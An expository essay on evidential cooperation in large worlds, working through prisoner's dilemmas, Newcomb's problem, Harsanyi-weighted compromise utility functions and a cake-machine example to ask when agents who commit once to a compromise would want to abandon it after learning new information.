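# Committing once to a cooperative policy: when agents can bind themselves and when new information leaves their compromise unchanged

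## What does it mean to treat cooperation as a single decision?

Agents with different goals can often do better by all following one compromise than by each pursuing its own goals. A compromise here is a joint plan that gives weight to several agents' goals and that each of them, when adopting it, prefers to everyone pursuing only their own. Game theorists and decision theorists ask when it is rational to join such a plan, how the members should share the gains, and what could hold them to it.

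Much of the theory treats cooperation as a single decision, meaning that an agent adopts the compromise once and nothing it learns later changes the terms. This is a simplification, because agents keep learning after they join. One may find out that it has far more to give than it thought, or that its partners have nothing it wants. The simplification matters most in theories that grew out of the prisoner's dilemma and deal with cooperation between similar agents who can never meet, since no court or reputation holds those agents to the deal.

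### The prisoner's dilemma between near-copies

In the prisoner's dilemma two players, out of contact with each other, each choose between a cooperative and a selfish act. The selfish act pays more whatever the other player does, yet two selfish players end up worse off than two cooperative ones. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, told the story with money. A thousand dollars lies in front of each prisoner, who can take it or leave it. Leaving it earns a prisoner nothing, but the other prisoner then receives a million. One prisoner's winnings look like this:

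| | The other takes the thousand | The other leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| He takes the thousand | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| He leaves it | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose now that the other prisoner is a near-copy who thinks so similarly that he will very probably decide the same way. An agent who follows evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. He leaves the thousand, because if he does, the near-copy has probably left his as well and the million will probably come. An agent who follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best expected effects. He takes the thousand, because his choice has no effect on the other cell and taking the money makes him a thousand dollars richer whether or not the million comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and effect with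 a coin of unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next but does not cause it.

The two theories use different probabilities in the same calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the other prisoner leaves his thousand given that this one leaves his, and *q* the probability that the other takes his given that this one takes his. On the evidential calculation, leaving the money is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking it is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *q*), so leaving it is better when the average of *p* and *q* exceeds 0.5005. A causal theorist uses the same probability of getting the million for both choices, so the million cancels and taking the thousand is always better by a thousand. As Lewis pointed out, the theories disagree even when the prisoners' resemblance predicts the other's choice only slightly better than a coin toss. Lewis himself sided with the causal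 theorist, however alike the prisoners might be.

Replacing the near-copy with a reliable predictor turns the puzzle into Newcomb's problem. An agent may take a closed box alone or take it along with a visible thousand dollars, and the closed box holds a million dollars only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the thousand. Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box get rich, and causal theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31 percent of 1,071 philosophers favoured taking one box and 39 percent favoured taking both. Among 48 specialists in decision theory, 21 percent favoured one box and 73 percent favoured both. Language models also produce both arguments. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, reasoning to defection in one answer and to cooperation in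 another, although the stated similarity was 80 percent in both.

### Similar agents in a large universe

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) combines the evidential argument with a hypothesis from physics that the universe is vast and contains civilisations that nobody on Earth will ever observe or reach. It begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to each other. Each C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen people, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. If everyone sends D, each gets $5. If everyone sends C, each gets $38. Someone who sends D while the other nineteen send C gets $43, so each person is tempted to send D.

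If the twenty are exact copies in identical circumstances, that last outcome cannot happen, and each player is in effect choosing between $5 and $38. If they differ slightly, say because one has lost a childhood memory or received the letter in another typeface, they will still very likely make the same decision. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality and denied that it needed any odd sort of causation: "Schoolchildren do not choose what 507 divided by 13 is; they figure it out."

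Oesterheld argues that agents scattered across a large universe resemble the twenty players, provided that they care about what happens far away. Some of them make decisions in similar ways. They want different things, cannot influence one another, and can sometimes do a lot for someone else's goals while giving up little progress on their own. He imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can remove a bit more of it, worth 1 to her, or build a flourishing society worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about other things. Far away, an art lover lives in a world already full of art and also full of misery that she could easily relieve. If the two make decisions in similar ways, each one's choice to help the other is evidence that the other does the same.

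Suppose the choices of *n* agents match perfectly, and each agent can produce either *b* utility for itself or *c* for each of *k* randomly chosen members of the group. If all of them help, each can expect to be helped *k* times, gaining *kc*, so helping is better whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. With *k* = 1, an agent should serve a stranger's goals whenever it can do so more efficiently than its own. Real correlations between decisions would be much weaker, but a large enough number of agents could make up for this. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect ten million additional cooperators.

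The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the literature gives its older name, multiverse-wide superrationality, and notes that the centre, where some of the work took place, does not currently consider it a research priority. The idea depends on decisions correlating between agents with different values, since otherwise there is nobody to trade with, but there is serious doubt that they do. Oesterheld thought they would, because agents with almost any goal can use the same method of deciding. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. If that model is right, humans have few real partners, and the terms of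 the compromise matter less to them.

### One utility function for everyone

In the letter game everybody knows what cooperating consists of. Once agents differ in resources and in what they can do for each other, "cooperate" no longer picks out an act. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a paper he first wrote in 2018, works through a small example. Alice has ten units of a resource and Bob has five, and each can spend them on Alice's goals or on Bob's. Every unit spent on Alice's goals gives her one unit of utility. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so that *x* units which one person spends on them give him √(2*x*). If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice ends up with 10 and Bob with about 3.16. This pair of numbers is the disagreement point, what each party gets if there is no compromise. If instead each spends about 1.85 units on Bob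 and the rest on Alice, she gets 11.3 and he gets about 3.85. (That plan comes from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two gains.)

What should Alice be maximising when she spends 1.85 units on Bob? The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that answers this in general form. Suppose the compromise has a utility function of its own, and suppose it meets one modest requirement: whenever every participant expects at least as much from one plan as from another, the compromise ranks the first plan at least as high. Then, apart from the choice of scale, its utility function can only be a weighted sum of the participants' utility functions,

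$$u^* = \lambda_1 u_1 + \lambda_2 u_2 + \dots + \lambda_n u_n ,$$

where no weight λ is negative. This sum is the compromise utility function, and the weights say how much each participant's utility counts in it. For Alice and Bob the plan above corresponds to a weight of 1 on her utility and about 1.92 on his. Each of them, maximising that sum separately, stops spending on Bob at 1.85 units.

Harsanyi's theorem allows Alice and Bob to maximise different sums, each leaning towards their own goals, but this would waste resources. Say Alice gives Bob's utility a weight of 1 and Bob gives it a weight of 3. She then spends half a unit on him and he spends four and a half on himself, so his utility is 4. If each had spent two and a half on him, his utility would have been 4.47 and Alice's would have been unchanged. Oesterheld argued that in a full compromise everyone maximises the same sum, but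 acknowledged that he had no formal proof. Treutlein later proved this for agents whose utility adds up separate contributions from each place and whose options vary smoothly. The proof therefore doesn't cover some views, such as caring about the average happiness of everyone in the universe.

The theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be. Equal weights don't work as a default, because multiplying an agent's utility function by a hundred doesn't change the agent's preferences but makes the function count a hundred times as much in the sum. Oesterheld proposes weights that give everyone the same expected gain, and Treutlein requires at least that everyone expect some gain. Both standards depend on what the participants expect, and so on what they know at the time. Oesterheld describes two agents with a remote-controlled cake machine who agree on fair weights one day and find them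 lopsided the next, when they learn which flavour the machine makes.

### The one-off assumption

A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what to do for each thing one might learn. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) gives the classic picture of an ideal agent who decides "now", once and for all, what to do in every contingency. An agent who will learn whether something is true before choosing between two acts has four possible policies: do the first act in either case, do the second in either case, or match the acts to the answer in one of two ways. Choosing among these four policies is a single decision, even though the agent acts later.

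In the preliminaries to his model, Treutlein treats cooperation as a one-off decision of this kind, such as a commitment to a policy or a decision to maximise some compromise utility function in the future. He assumes that agents can commit themselves to the compromise, and that new information about their own situation in the universe will not change it. He finds this plausible if either the agents can really bind themselves or they never learn enough for their assessment of the situation to change in a relevant way. An agent who is bound keeps to the compromise even if she later learns something that makes her regret it, and one who never learns such a thing has no reason to abandon it.

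Committing to a policy and committing to a utility function sound like different things, but in simple cases they lead to the same conduct. Savage shows that the act his agent would pick in advance for the case where some fact holds is also the act it prefers once it knows that the fact holds. So an agent who has truly adopted the compromise utility function can write out the whole plan beforehand or work out each step as it comes. (Exceptions arise where other parties respond to the policy itself, and these exceptions are the home ground of updateless decision theories, which choose the policy that looked best before the news even after the news has arrived.)

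The assumption that a compromise "stays fixed" could refer to the actions, the weights or the membership. Suppose Alice and Bob both discover after agreeing that Bob has only one unit to spend. Under the original weighted sum, spending on Bob comes first until it reaches 1.85 units, so he now spends his single unit on himself and nothing on Alice, where he had expected to spend 3.15 units on her. This changes his action substantially but leaves the compromise unchanged, because the same weights already prescribed this action for this case. Lowering the weight on Bob's utility from 1.92, as Alice might ask, would revise the compromise. Dropping out and spending all ten of her units on herself would revise it more drastically.

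Treutlein's assumption requires only that the weights and the membership of the compromise stay fixed. Actions can still change as agents learn more, and nobody in this literature requires otherwise. In Oesterheld's example, someone who bites into an apple and finds it foul throws it away, and would have chosen that response beforehand. Membership can break down even without new information. In a bargaining problem, either everyone accepts the plan or everyone falls back to the disagreement point. But among many agents, a subgroup may see from the start that it would do better with a smaller compromise of its own, and Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution sometimes gives a subgroup this reason to leave.

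Treating cooperation as a single decision makes the problem much simpler. A bargaining problem consists of the players, the combinations of utility they can jointly reach, and the disagreement point, and a solution is one of those combinations. Time is not part of the problem, so a single list of expected utilities, assessed at one moment, stands in for years of learning and acting. Decades of results from economics then apply. Even Treutlein's fuller model, which makes agents uncertain about one another, has this structure. Each agent does all its learning before the bargain: it learns its own values and circumstances, uses them to form beliefs about the others, and then takes its part in the compromise.

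Treating cooperation as a single decision leaves out timing and enforcement. An agent who settles the terms before knowing her own circumstances faces a different bargain from one who settles them afterwards, and we can't determine which moment is the right one from a model that leaves out time. Bargaining theory also assumes that the parties can make a binding agreement, but Treutlein points out that no one can enforce anything between distant parts of the universe. Each agent therefore has to bind herself, and she may still have her old goals after deciding to maximise a sum in which they are one term among many.

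A complete policy is also enormous. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, and with two acts available in each case there are 2 to the power of 1,024 policies. Savage knew that nobody plans a life this way and confined his theory to artificially small problems. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the contrast with two proverbs he used: "look before you leap" is sound advice where it is feasible, but in a large world one sometimes has to "cross that bridge when you come to it". An agent in a universe full of unknown civilisations is clearly in a large world. A compromise utility function eases the difficulty somewhat, because it can rank options that nobody had thought of when adopting it.

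The letter game also makes the evidence look simpler than it would be. Each of the twenty players posts one letter, and that letter is the only evidence a player's own conduct provides about the others. Someone who acts on a compromise for forty years decides many times whether to continue. On the evidential view, each of those later choices, including a choice to stop, is also evidence about her distant partners.

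## How can news turn an agent against a compromise it was right to accept?

An agent can be right to join a compromise and later be right that it would do better without it. The cake machine Oesterheld describes is an example simple enough to check by hand.

### Three ways to share a cake machine

Agent 1 values a strawberry cake at 2 and a vanilla cake at 1, while agent 2 values vanilla at 2 and strawberry at 1. On day one neither agent has any cake, but both know that on day two each will receive two buttons for a machine that makes only one flavour, which they will learn when the buttons arrive. One button sends a cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends 1.2 cakes to the other agent. Each agent can press only one button. The two cannot communicate, but they think about cooperation in exactly the same way, so they can still settle on the same terms. Oesterheld gives no odds,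 so we will assume for now that the two flavours are equally likely.

With no compromise, each agent sends itself a cake. Agent 1 gets 2 if the machine makes strawberry and 1 if it makes vanilla, and agent 2 gets the reverse. Seen from day one, each expects

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1.5 .$$

Now suppose they settle the terms on day one. Their positions mirror each other, so equal weights seem fair, and both will maximise $u_1 + u_2$. Say the machine turns out to make vanilla. Agent 1 can add 1 to the sum by sending itself a cake, or 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 by sending 1.2 cakes to agent 2, so it sends them to agent 2. Agent 2 can add 2 by sending itself a cake, or 1.2 by sending cakes to agent 1, so it sends itself the cake. Agent 2 ends up with 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 to it, and agent 1 with nothing. A strawberry machine reverses the roles, so on day one each expects

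$$\tfrac12 \cdot 4.4 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 2.2 .$$

Alternatively, they could set the terms afresh on day two. If the machine makes vanilla, every cake matters twice as much to agent 2 as to agent 1, and equal weights no longer look neutral. Oesterheld suggests that $2u_1 + u_2$ might then be the more natural choice. These are the weights that variance normalisation gives, a method that rescales the utility functions so that each varies equally widely over the possible outcomes. Agent 1 now adds 2 × 1 = 2 to the sum with a cake for itself and 2.4 with 1.2 cakes for agent 2. Agent 2 adds 2 with a cake for itself and 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 with 1.2 cakes for agent 1. Both therefore send their cakes across, which gives agent 1 a utility of 1.2 and agent 2 a utility of 2.4. With a strawberry machine the figures change places, and on day one each expects

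$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2.4 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1.2 = 1.8 .$$

| | Agent 1, if vanilla | Agent 2, if vanilla | Each agent's expectation on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fresh terms on day two | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Day-one terms kept | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Any weight on agent 1's utility between about 1.67 and 2.4 leads to the same swap, so the weight doesn't have to be exactly 2. Variance normalisation doesn't always work out this well for everyone, however. Treutlein constructs a game in which it picks a plan that leaves one player with −1, when she would have had 0 without any compromise.

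The day-one terms are worth the most, even though the swap produces more cake (2.4 cakes against 2.2), because they give all of the cake to whichever agent likes the flavour better. Total utility is 4.4, compared with 3.6 under the swap. In effect, each agent gives up its cake in the flavour it cares less about in return for extra cake in its favourite. They can make this trade only while both flavours are still possible, because once they know that the machine makes vanilla, agent 2 has no strawberry cake to offer in return.

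### The same terms on day two

The buttons arrive and the machine makes vanilla. If agent 1 keeps to the old terms, it gets nothing, whereas it would get 1.2 under new terms and 1 with no compromise. It can't offer agent 2 a change that benefits them both, because agent 2 is already getting the most that the two of them could send it.

Agent 1 would press the same button under the old and new terms, since both tell it to send its cakes to agent 2. Only agent 2's choice differs. So agent 1 can secure 1 by backing out, but it can get 1.2 only if agent 2 also adopts the new weights. Because the two agents think so similarly, an evidential decision theorist in agent 1's place could take its own change of weights as evidence that agent 2 has changed too. (This assumes that they still think alike after the news, although agent 2 would now rather keep the old terms.) Keeping to the old terms is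 likewise evidence that agent 2 is keeping to them, but this doesn't benefit agent 1, because with a vanilla machine agent 2 would just send itself a cake. That evidence would be worth more if there were many such pairs of agents and some of them had strawberry machines.

If agent 1 accepted the terms on day one but planned to back out if the machine makes vanilla, agent 2 would reason the same way and plan to back out if it makes strawberry. The losing agent would then send itself a cake, as the other would anyway, and both would expect 1.5, the same as with no compromise. If the winner always agreed to fresh terms instead, each would expect 1.8. An agent can expect 2.2 only if the loser keeps to the original terms whichever flavour the machine makes.

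### How likely can the bad news be?

Agent 1 accepted an even chance of ending up with nothing, and it would have been wrong to accept just any odds. Let *p* be the probability, on day one, that the machine makes vanilla. Agent 1 then expects

- 4.4(1 − *p*) if both keep the day-one terms,
- 2.4(1 − *p*) + 1.2*p* = 2.4 − 1.2*p* if they set fresh terms on day two,
- 2(1 − *p*) + *p* = 2 − *p* if there is no compromise.

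The day-one terms beat fresh terms when 3.2*p* is less than 2, or when the probability of vanilla is below 62.5 percent. They beat no compromise when 3.4*p* is less than 2.4, or when that probability is below about 70.6 percent. Between these two limits, agent 1 prefers the day-one terms to no deal but would rather wait for fresh terms. At 65 percent, for instance, it expects 1.54 from the day-one terms, 1.62 from waiting and 1.35 from no compromise.

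Agent 2's limits mirror agent 1's, so both agents prefer equal weights to waiting only when the chance of vanilla is between 37.5 and 62.5 percent. Outside that range, they could still agree early on other weights. If the chance of vanilla is 75 percent, they could double the weight on agent 1's utility whatever the flavour. Agent 1 would then receive all the cake if the machine made strawberry, and the two would swap if it made vanilla. Agent 1 would expect 2 instead of the 1.25 it gets with no compromise, and agent 2 would expect 1.8 instead of 1.75. But agent 2 would do even better by waiting, which would give it an expected 2.1.

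Treutlein requires that even updateless agents expect some gain from a compromise. They too start with beliefs about how they will fare, and a rational agent rejects a trade that looks bad on those beliefs. If agent 1 had initially given vanilla an 80 percent chance, accepting equal weights would have been a mistake from the start, since it could expect only 0.88 from them and 1.2 from no compromise.

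### Can the complaint and the agreement both be right?

Agent 1 complains on day two because it gets 0 from a vanilla machine under the compromise and would have got 1.2 under the other terms. It agreed on day one because the compromise gave it 2.2 on average over both flavours, compared with 1.8 under the other terms. Both comparisons are correct. Learning the flavour doesn't show that the odds were wrong, any more than losing a coin toss shows that the coin was biased. Agent 1 would have a different complaint if it found out that the manufacturer makes nine vanilla machines for every strawberry one and that it could have looked this up, because it would then have misjudged the bargain when it accepted.

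People still disagree about which comparison should guide agent 1 when it presses a button. One argument for reopening the terms is that a compromise exists to make cooperation worthwhile for agents with different goals, and this one no longer benefits agent 1. It is hard to see why agent 1 should defer to a judgment it made when it knew less. But agents who always reopen the terms do worse on average, and they can foresee this. On day one, each would give up as much as 0.4 units of utility for a reliable way to stop both from reopening the terms later. Oesterheld concludes that each agent should prefer to commit itself on day one, despite the good chance of a net loss.

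Biologists and economists study a similar conflict in the evolution of cooperation. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, argue that a commitment to unselfish behaviour can raise an individual's fitness even though the behaviour itself lowers it, because others treat a committed individual differently. Agent 2, by contrast, never observes agent 1's commitment and can't respond to it. Agent 1 still benefits from committing because the two think alike, so agent 2 makes the same commitment.

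### News that leaves everyone worse off

In the cake machine example, somebody always gains from keeping the old terms. In other cases, acting on the news hurts everyone. Oesterheld adds a postal worker to the letter game, where sending C gives every other player $2 and sending D gives the sender $5. One player has written C on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The postal worker, who predicts the players' answers almost perfectly, tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will send D, and offers her a pen in case she wants to change her answer.

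If she believes him, she learns almost nothing more about the others from her own choice. Sending C would earn her $2 and sending D would earn her $7, so she switches to D. But the postal worker has told the other players much the same thing, and most of them switched for the same reason. If all twenty switch, each gets $5 instead of $38. Any one player would profit from hearing the prediction alone, but they all end up poorer when everyone hears one. They could have avoided this by resolving beforehand to send C whatever they heard, because a prediction that most players would send D would then no longer lead them to do so.

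*Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) models a comparable loss among experts who share the same goals but disagree about the facts. If they bargain after seeing new data, they can end up with less, whatever the truth turns out to be, than under some rule they could have agreed on beforehand. Such a rule works only if they can commit to refusing any later renegotiation.

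### Two brothers and a pizza

*Cooperation heuristics* (Gloor 2018), the second part of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR* (multiverse-wide superrationality), makes the same point without mathematics. Two brothers are sharing a pizza. An equal split would ordinarily be fair, but tonight one brother happens, by chance, to be much hungrier and also to like pizza more. If they had settled on a rule before either knew who would be hungrier, it would have been rational for both to agree that the hungrier one gets more. The less hungry brother now does worse under that rule than with an equal split, like agent 1 with the vanilla machine.

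The brothers learn about themselves, whereas the cake agents learn a fact about a machine and keep the tastes they had on day one. An agent can therefore turn against a compromise without learning anything about the outside world, just by finding out how much it wants something compared with its partner. The cake agents can also settle their terms on day one, but the brothers never agreed on anything. They have to work out what they would have agreed to at some point in the past, and the less hungry one has to give up pizza on that basis.

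Gloor finds the argument intriguing but doubts that people should rely on it, especially when cooperating with distant strangers. He suspects that people would not follow through once they knew they were losing. He also doubts that there was ever a moment when nobody had any idea who would benefit. Even someone who has thought little about the compromise probably has a rough sense of whether it will favour their own values. A small difference in these expectations can break the link between the parties' decisions, since a person who commits because they expect to win can't assume that someone without that expectation will commit too.

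In the cake machine example, even a 65 percent chance of vanilla might be enough to make the agents disagree about when to commit. If both hold that estimate on day one, agent 2 is eager to fix equal weights at once, while agent 1 would rather wait. Agent 2's eagerness is then poor evidence that agent 1 will commit, even though they reason the same way.

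## Which news matters when the partners are spread over a large universe?

In the cake machine example, learning one fact is enough to turn an agent against the compromise. Agent 1 has only one partner and one machine, so once it learns the flavour, it knows exactly what it will get under the compromise. An agent whose partners are spread over a large universe mostly learns about its own part of that universe, which reveals much less about how it will fare overall. Treutlein's assumption might therefore hold even for agents who can't bind themselves, because they might never learn enough to want a different compromise.

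Oesterheld doubts that the weights would shift much once agents have taken a few basic factors into account. To revise its estimate of the gains from the compromise, an agent would need broad and reliable knowledge of the decisions its partners face elsewhere and how those decisions affect different values. Much also depends on unsettled questions, such as whether a civilisation can create new universes in a laboratory, and probably on others that nobody has thought of yet. An agent that finds the weights put it at a disadvantage in its own universe also has to consider that it may benefit from them in others.

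We can call news local if it concerns only the agent's own situation, such as its resources or the flavour its machine makes. News is global if it concerns the whole population of agents: how common different values are, what opportunities agents have, and how strongly their decisions correlate. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the ideal compromise as one that reflects the distribution of values among everyone who cooperates, so global news could change its terms. Oesterheld argues that agents get plenty of local news, which matters little, and hardly any global news.

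### A universe full of cake machines

We can test this by extending the cake example to a large universe (the extension isn't Oesterheld's). Suppose there are vast numbers of pairs, each with one machine, a strawberry lover and a vanilla lover. Every agent wants its own kind to eat well everywhere and gives no special weight to its own meals. A share *f* of the machines makes vanilla and the rest make strawberry. Under the day-one terms, agents whose machine makes the flavour they like less send 1.2 cakes to their partner, and all others keep their cake.

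Take a strawberry lover with a vanilla machine. Its own cake hardly counts among so many, so it mainly cares about what its choice indicates about other agents. Assume that all strawberry lovers with vanilla machines choose alike. If they give, their kind loses a cake worth 1 in a share *f* of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, vanilla lovers with strawberry machines face the mirror image of the same choice, and each one that gives brings the strawberry lovers 2.4. Let *r* be the amount by which our agent's giving raises the probability that those mirrored agents give. Then giving pays if

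$$2.4\,r\,(1-f) \ge f .$$

If half the machines make vanilla, *r* has to be at least 0.42 for giving to be worthwhile. If the correlation is perfect (*r* = 1), giving is worthwhile as long as no more than 70.6 percent of the machines make vanilla. For a single pair, 70.6 percent was also the highest chance of vanilla at which the day-one terms were better than no compromise. Here, the share of machines that make vanilla takes the place of that chance.

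What happens when our strawberry lover learns that its own machine makes vanilla? If it already knew *f*, nothing in the inequality changes. It loses its cake, but it always knew that some strawberry lovers would, and others of its kind are doing well wherever the machines make strawberry. The news that gave agent 1 a reason to back out therefore gives this agent none. (An agent who cared only about its own plate would still have that reason, since a vanilla machine leaves its plate empty.)

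The answer is different if nobody knows *f*. Suppose every share from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first, so the expected share of vanilla machines is one half. An agent is more likely to see a vanilla machine if most machines make vanilla, so seeing one raises the expected share to two thirds. A strawberry lover who sees one will give only if *r* is at least 0.83. If *r* is 0.6, it would have agreed to give before looking at its machine but refuses afterwards. Vanilla lovers who see a strawberry machine refuse for the same reason. If half the machines actually make vanilla, each kind of agent averages 1.5 per pair instead of the 2.2 it could have had.

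How much one observation affects an agent depends on what it already knew. If it had seen 98 other machines, half of them vanilla, before it saw its own, one more vanilla machine raises the required *r* only from 0.417 to 0.425. With no earlier observations, a second vanilla machine would raise it to 1.25, which is higher than any correlation can be.

Oesterheld's point that we know very little about the universe therefore supports his conclusion less than it might seem to. An agent can ignore one more local fact if it already knows a lot about the population, but with almost no other knowledge it may have to treat that fact as its best evidence about everyone else. Oesterheld looks to evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution for clues about the values of distant agents, and nearly all the data in those fields come from one planet. He could reply that an agent's surroundings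 are a poor sample of such a varied universe, so local facts should change its beliefs about the rest less. But agents could reasonably disagree about how much to infer from local evidence.

### When an agent's own position matters

Local news can also matter without revealing anything about the population. In one of Oesterheld's thought experiments, the laws of nature allow someone to reprogram parts of the universe, but doing so uses up resources that all civilisations share. Whoever discovers the method can exploit it fully, and further discoverers add nothing. He notes that a civilisation that finds it may be tempted to stop compromising. Its discovery is local news, but it now controls so much of what anyone could want that its own choice is no longer negligible in the average.

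An agent may also learn that nobody can help it. Oesterheld imagines a long list of people who each either add $5 to the next person's payoff or keep $2 for themselves. They care only about their own money and make decisions in similar ways. Someone who doesn't know her place on the list almost certainly has a person before her, and if she gives, that is evidence that this person gives too. If everyone knows their place, the first person has nothing to gain from giving and keeps the $2. The second person works this out and does the same, and so does everyone after them in turn.

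Some civilisations might find themselves so far ahead that weaker ones can do nothing for them directly. They can still gain from the compromise if they care about their values everywhere, because the weaker civilisations can help other agents who share those values.

### A condition for gaining from the compromise

Treutlein gives a general condition for when agents gain from cooperating. He sorts agents into types, where a type consists of an agent's values and its circumstances. In one example, a prisoner's dilemma has two equally common types. A cooperative act produces 2 units of utility for each type, and a selfish act produces 3 for the agent's own type and nothing for the other. An agent that cooperates gives up one unit directly, but if the others' decisions match its own, each of them provides it with 2 units instead of an average of 1.5. With one other player, cooperating yields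 4 units and acting selfishly yields 4.5, so the agent should be selfish. With ten others, cooperating yields 22 and acting selfishly yields 18, so it should cooperate.

As the number of agents grows, the unit that the agent gives up directly matters less and less, and in a very large universe Treutlein drops it altogether. What remains are the effects of other agents' choices. Write α for what each type does under the compromise and β for what it does when everyone pursues only their own goals. Let $u_{t',t}$ be the utility that an agent of type *t′* produces for type *t*, and let $p(t' \mid t)$ be the probability, in the eyes of an agent of type *t*, that any given other agent has type *t′*. Then type *t* gains from the compromise, or at least doesn't lose, if

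$$\sum_{t' \neq t} p(t' \mid t)\,\bigl[u_{t',t}(\alpha_{t'}) - u_{t',t}(\beta_{t'})\bigr] \;\ge\; p(t \mid t)\,\bigl[u_{t,t}(\beta_t) - u_{t,t}(\alpha_t)\bigr].$$

The left side is the help that type *t* expects from all the other types. The right side is what it loses because agents of its own type spend some of their effort on others. The cake condition is a special case with perfect correlation, where the help is worth 2.4 and the loss 1.

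This inequality uses the beliefs an agent has after learning its own type. If the agent learns something more, we can put its new beliefs into the same inequality to check whether the old plan still beats having no compromise. Local news that doesn't change those beliefs has no effect on the result. Even if the agent still gains from the old plan, it might prefer different weights.

Two assumptions in the model limit how far we can rely on this. Treutlein assumes that all agents had the same beliefs before any of them learned its type. He also assumes that there are few types compared with agents, and warns that if there were about as many types as agents, an agent's own contribution might not become negligible. Real agents differ in many ways, so it matters a good deal how coarsely we may sort them into types.

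Treutlein also uses the inequality to identify dependency equilibria, a concept he takes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, each agent's act is at least as good as any alternative, given what each act would indicate about the others. A plan qualifies if it leaves every type at least as well off as having no compromise, because each agent may believe that if it departs from the plan, everyone else will act selfishly. The old terms and many rival terms can therefore all be equilibria, even after the news, so an agent needs some other reason to choose among them.

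### How quickly the gains shrink

Treutlein works out two examples in which each of two types thinks other agents are more likely to share its own values than the other type's. In one, each agent has one unit of a resource, and spending it on a type's goals produces utility equal to the square root of the amount spent. In the other, each has a billion units and utility is the logarithm of the amount, so returns diminish much faster. He uses the Nash bargaining solution to set the terms for each level of belief.

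If agents think that half of all other agents share their values, the compromise raises their expected utility by about 41 percent in the square-root model. If they think that three quarters do, the gain is only about 5 percent. In the logarithmic model, the corresponding gains are about 93 percent and about 30 percent.

The gains fall so steeply in the square-root model because the change in belief reduces them in two ways. An agent expects fewer others to have the other type's values, so it has fewer potential helpers. Each type also has less reason to help the other, and the share of resources it spends on the other type drops from a half to a tenth. In the logarithmic model, that share drops only to a quarter.

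These figures show what a new compromise would be worth at each level of belief. To see what happens to an old one, suppose both types had agreed to split their resources evenly when they thought that half of all others shared their values. The even-split columns add this case to Treutlein's calculations.

| Share of others thought to have one's own values | Square root, fresh terms | Square root, even split kept | Logarithm, fresh terms | Logarithm, even split kept |
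|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +41% | +41% | +93% | +93% |
| 75% | +5% | −6% | +30% | +29% |
| 90% | +0.6% | −21% | +9% | +7% |

With square-root returns, the old terms become worse than no compromise once agents think that more than 71 percent of the others share their values. With logarithmic returns and a billion units, this happens only at about 97 percent, and until then new terms are hardly better than the old ones. This is because giving away half of a billion units lowers the utility from the agent's own spending only from 20.7 to 20.0, compared with a drop from 1 to 0.71 in the square-root model. Very rich agents with rapidly diminishing returns could therefore keep an old compromise even if their beliefs changed a lot. With logarithmic returns but only a hundred units, the even split remains better than no compromise up to about 85 percent.

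In Treutlein's model, both types can think that three quarters of all agents share their values, because an agent's own type can be evidence about everyone else's. The same figures can also represent doubts about correlation. If some agents' decisions have no connection with one's own, those agents are left out of the calculation, and Treutlein shows that this has the same effect as giving their type a lower weight. Suppose that half of all agents share my values, and that my decision is connected with the decisions of all of them but with those of only a third of the other half. Then three quarters of the agents who matter to my choice share my values, as in the middle row of the table.

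### Whether decisions correlate across different values

If DiGiovanni's model of decision-making is right, correlations are stronger among agents who share values. An analogy with biology supports him. When two animals look and behave alike, the usual reason is common ancestry, and separate lineages arrive at the same form much less often. Similarly, two agents whose decisions match probably share something in their origins, such as genes or upbringing, that also shapes their values. A woman's decisions just after lunch are surely more likely to match those she would have made before lunch than those of an alien who happens to accept the same decision theory.

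News can itself weaken the correlation between two agents' decisions. For their decisions to correlate, the agents must use the same decision theory, form beliefs in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. Any fact that reaches only one of them could make them differ.

Oesterheld replies that agents with almost any goal can use the same method of deciding. This shows that partners with different values are possible, but not that they are common among the agents whose decisions match one's own. It also helps his case that people who want different things can reach the same answer when they think a question through. If agents join the compromise because of an argument, the similarity that matters is in how they respond to arguments, which may be less tied to their values than their temperament is.

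Large numbers don't remove the difficulty. Oesterheld's calculation with a billion agents shows that many weak correlations can outweigh what one agent gives up. But like-minded agents who follow its example give something up as well, and their losses multiply along with the gains. In the cake example we assumed that all strawberry lovers with vanilla machines choose alike. If our agent's giving raises the probability that they give by only *s*, the condition becomes

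$$2.4\,r\,(1-f) \ge s\,f .$$

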